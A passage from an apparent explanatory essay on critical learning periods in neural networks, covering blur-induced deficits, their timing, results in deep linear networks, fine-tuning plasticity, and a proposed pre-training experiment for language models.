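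The absence of fine detail can't fully explain the lasting harm from blur either, because random noise in the first stage also gave the network no fine detail to learn from, yet did less lasting harm. Achille and colleagues argue that blurred pictures teach the network that there is no fine structure. Gradient starvation could contribute too, because a network trained on blurred pictures already has coarse features that predict many labels.

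The damage also depended on when the blur began. A blur lasting 40 passes did the most damage when it began around pass 30, and little or none when it began much later. The researchers traced this to a change in which layers the network relied on. Normally it relied most on the middle layers, but training on blurred pictures made it rely more on higher ones. The network could partly reverse this change if the blur ended early, but after a long blur the middle layers remained underdeveloped.

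*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports much of the same behaviour in networks without activation functions. These networks have no ReLU units to become inactive, so inactive units can't be a necessary cause. The paper links the learning of features to competition between sources of information.

These networks were small, and blur removes a whole range of basic features at once, so a single missing feature might be much easier to add. Pre-trained layers can also change considerably when a task requires it. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, pre-trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on 5,000 more pictures. With correct labels, the early layers hardly changed. With random labels, the whole network changed so much that its representation was more similar to its randomly initialised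 state than to its pre-trained state. The early layers could still change, although memorising random labels doesn't show that they could learn a useful new feature.

Researchers could pre-train language models on data with and without a particular subject, varying the length of pre-training for both. They would then fine-tune all the models on two new tasks, one that depends on the subject and one that doesn't. If longer pre-training slowed learning in the models trained without the subject, but only on the task that depends on it, a general loss of plasticity could not be the reason.
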